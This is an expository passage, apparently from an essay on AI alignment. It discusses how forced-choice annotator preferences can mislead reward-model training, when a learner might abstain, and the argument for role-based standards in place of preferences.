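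Developers usually ask each annotator once and force a choice. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove how little developers can learn from the results. If annotators split evenly between two responses, half may firmly prefer each one, everyone may be wavering, or nobody may have a preference. Even the 74% majority for H could arise if only 48% of people preferred H and the other 52% had no preference and picked at random, since half of that group would add 26 percentage points to H's share.

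Two additions to the survey would separate these cases. An option to abstain reveals how many people have no preference, and repeated questions reveal how much of the disagreement lasts:

D(different people) − D(same person) = τ / 2

Each D is the chance that two answers to the same question disagree, and τ measures lasting disagreement between people. Saravanan and colleagues turn this into a rule. If many people abstain, the developer should ask for more information or make no judgement. If few abstain but the disagreement lasts, she should learn separate preferences for different people. Otherwise she can average the answers. They tested the rule only on artificial data that fit their assumptions, so how well it works with real annotators is unknown.

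Repeating the question helps resolve a conflict between choices and prices if one of the answers was a slip, but not if the person picks H and asks a higher price for L every time. Even after answering three times, some of the students who played for real money in 1971 reversed at every opportunity. By the usual tests of consistency, their choices and their prices would both count as genuine preferences.

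The learner could then abstain, much as Bernheim and Rangel's relation leaves H and L unranked. If it only drops the pair from the training data, the reward model will still rank H and L by analogy with other bets, because it gives every option a score. Dropping all such pairs would also leave mostly pairs in which one option is clearly better, so the model would learn little about trade-offs. To abstain properly, the system has to detect when its evidence doesn't settle the ranking and leave the decision to the person. A shopping assistant can do this by showing a customer both products, but a trustee who can't reach her client has to buy one of the bets.

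### Are preferences the wrong target?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object to the aim these policies share. They deny that preferences adequately represent what people value, and point out that the standard theory of rational choice doesn't show which preferences are acceptable. They propose that an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate those standards.

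This helps with some conflicts. A trustee has duties that don't depend on whether the client's choice or her price is more accurate. If the client's pension depends on the money, a rule against long shots would favour H. A doctor's duty to obtain consent favours the surgery her patient chose. In both cases, the trustee or doctor can use the standard to decide what to do without settling what the person really prefers.

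Standards help less when the role is to give people what they like. No professional duty determines which of two decent poems a chatbot should write, so the developer still has to ask readers and decide how to interpret their answers. The people who negotiate the standards will also have to vote on drafts, rate them or say what they would give up to get them, and those answers may conflict too. But these people can explain their answers to each other and argue about them, unlike annotators who see two responses and click on one.
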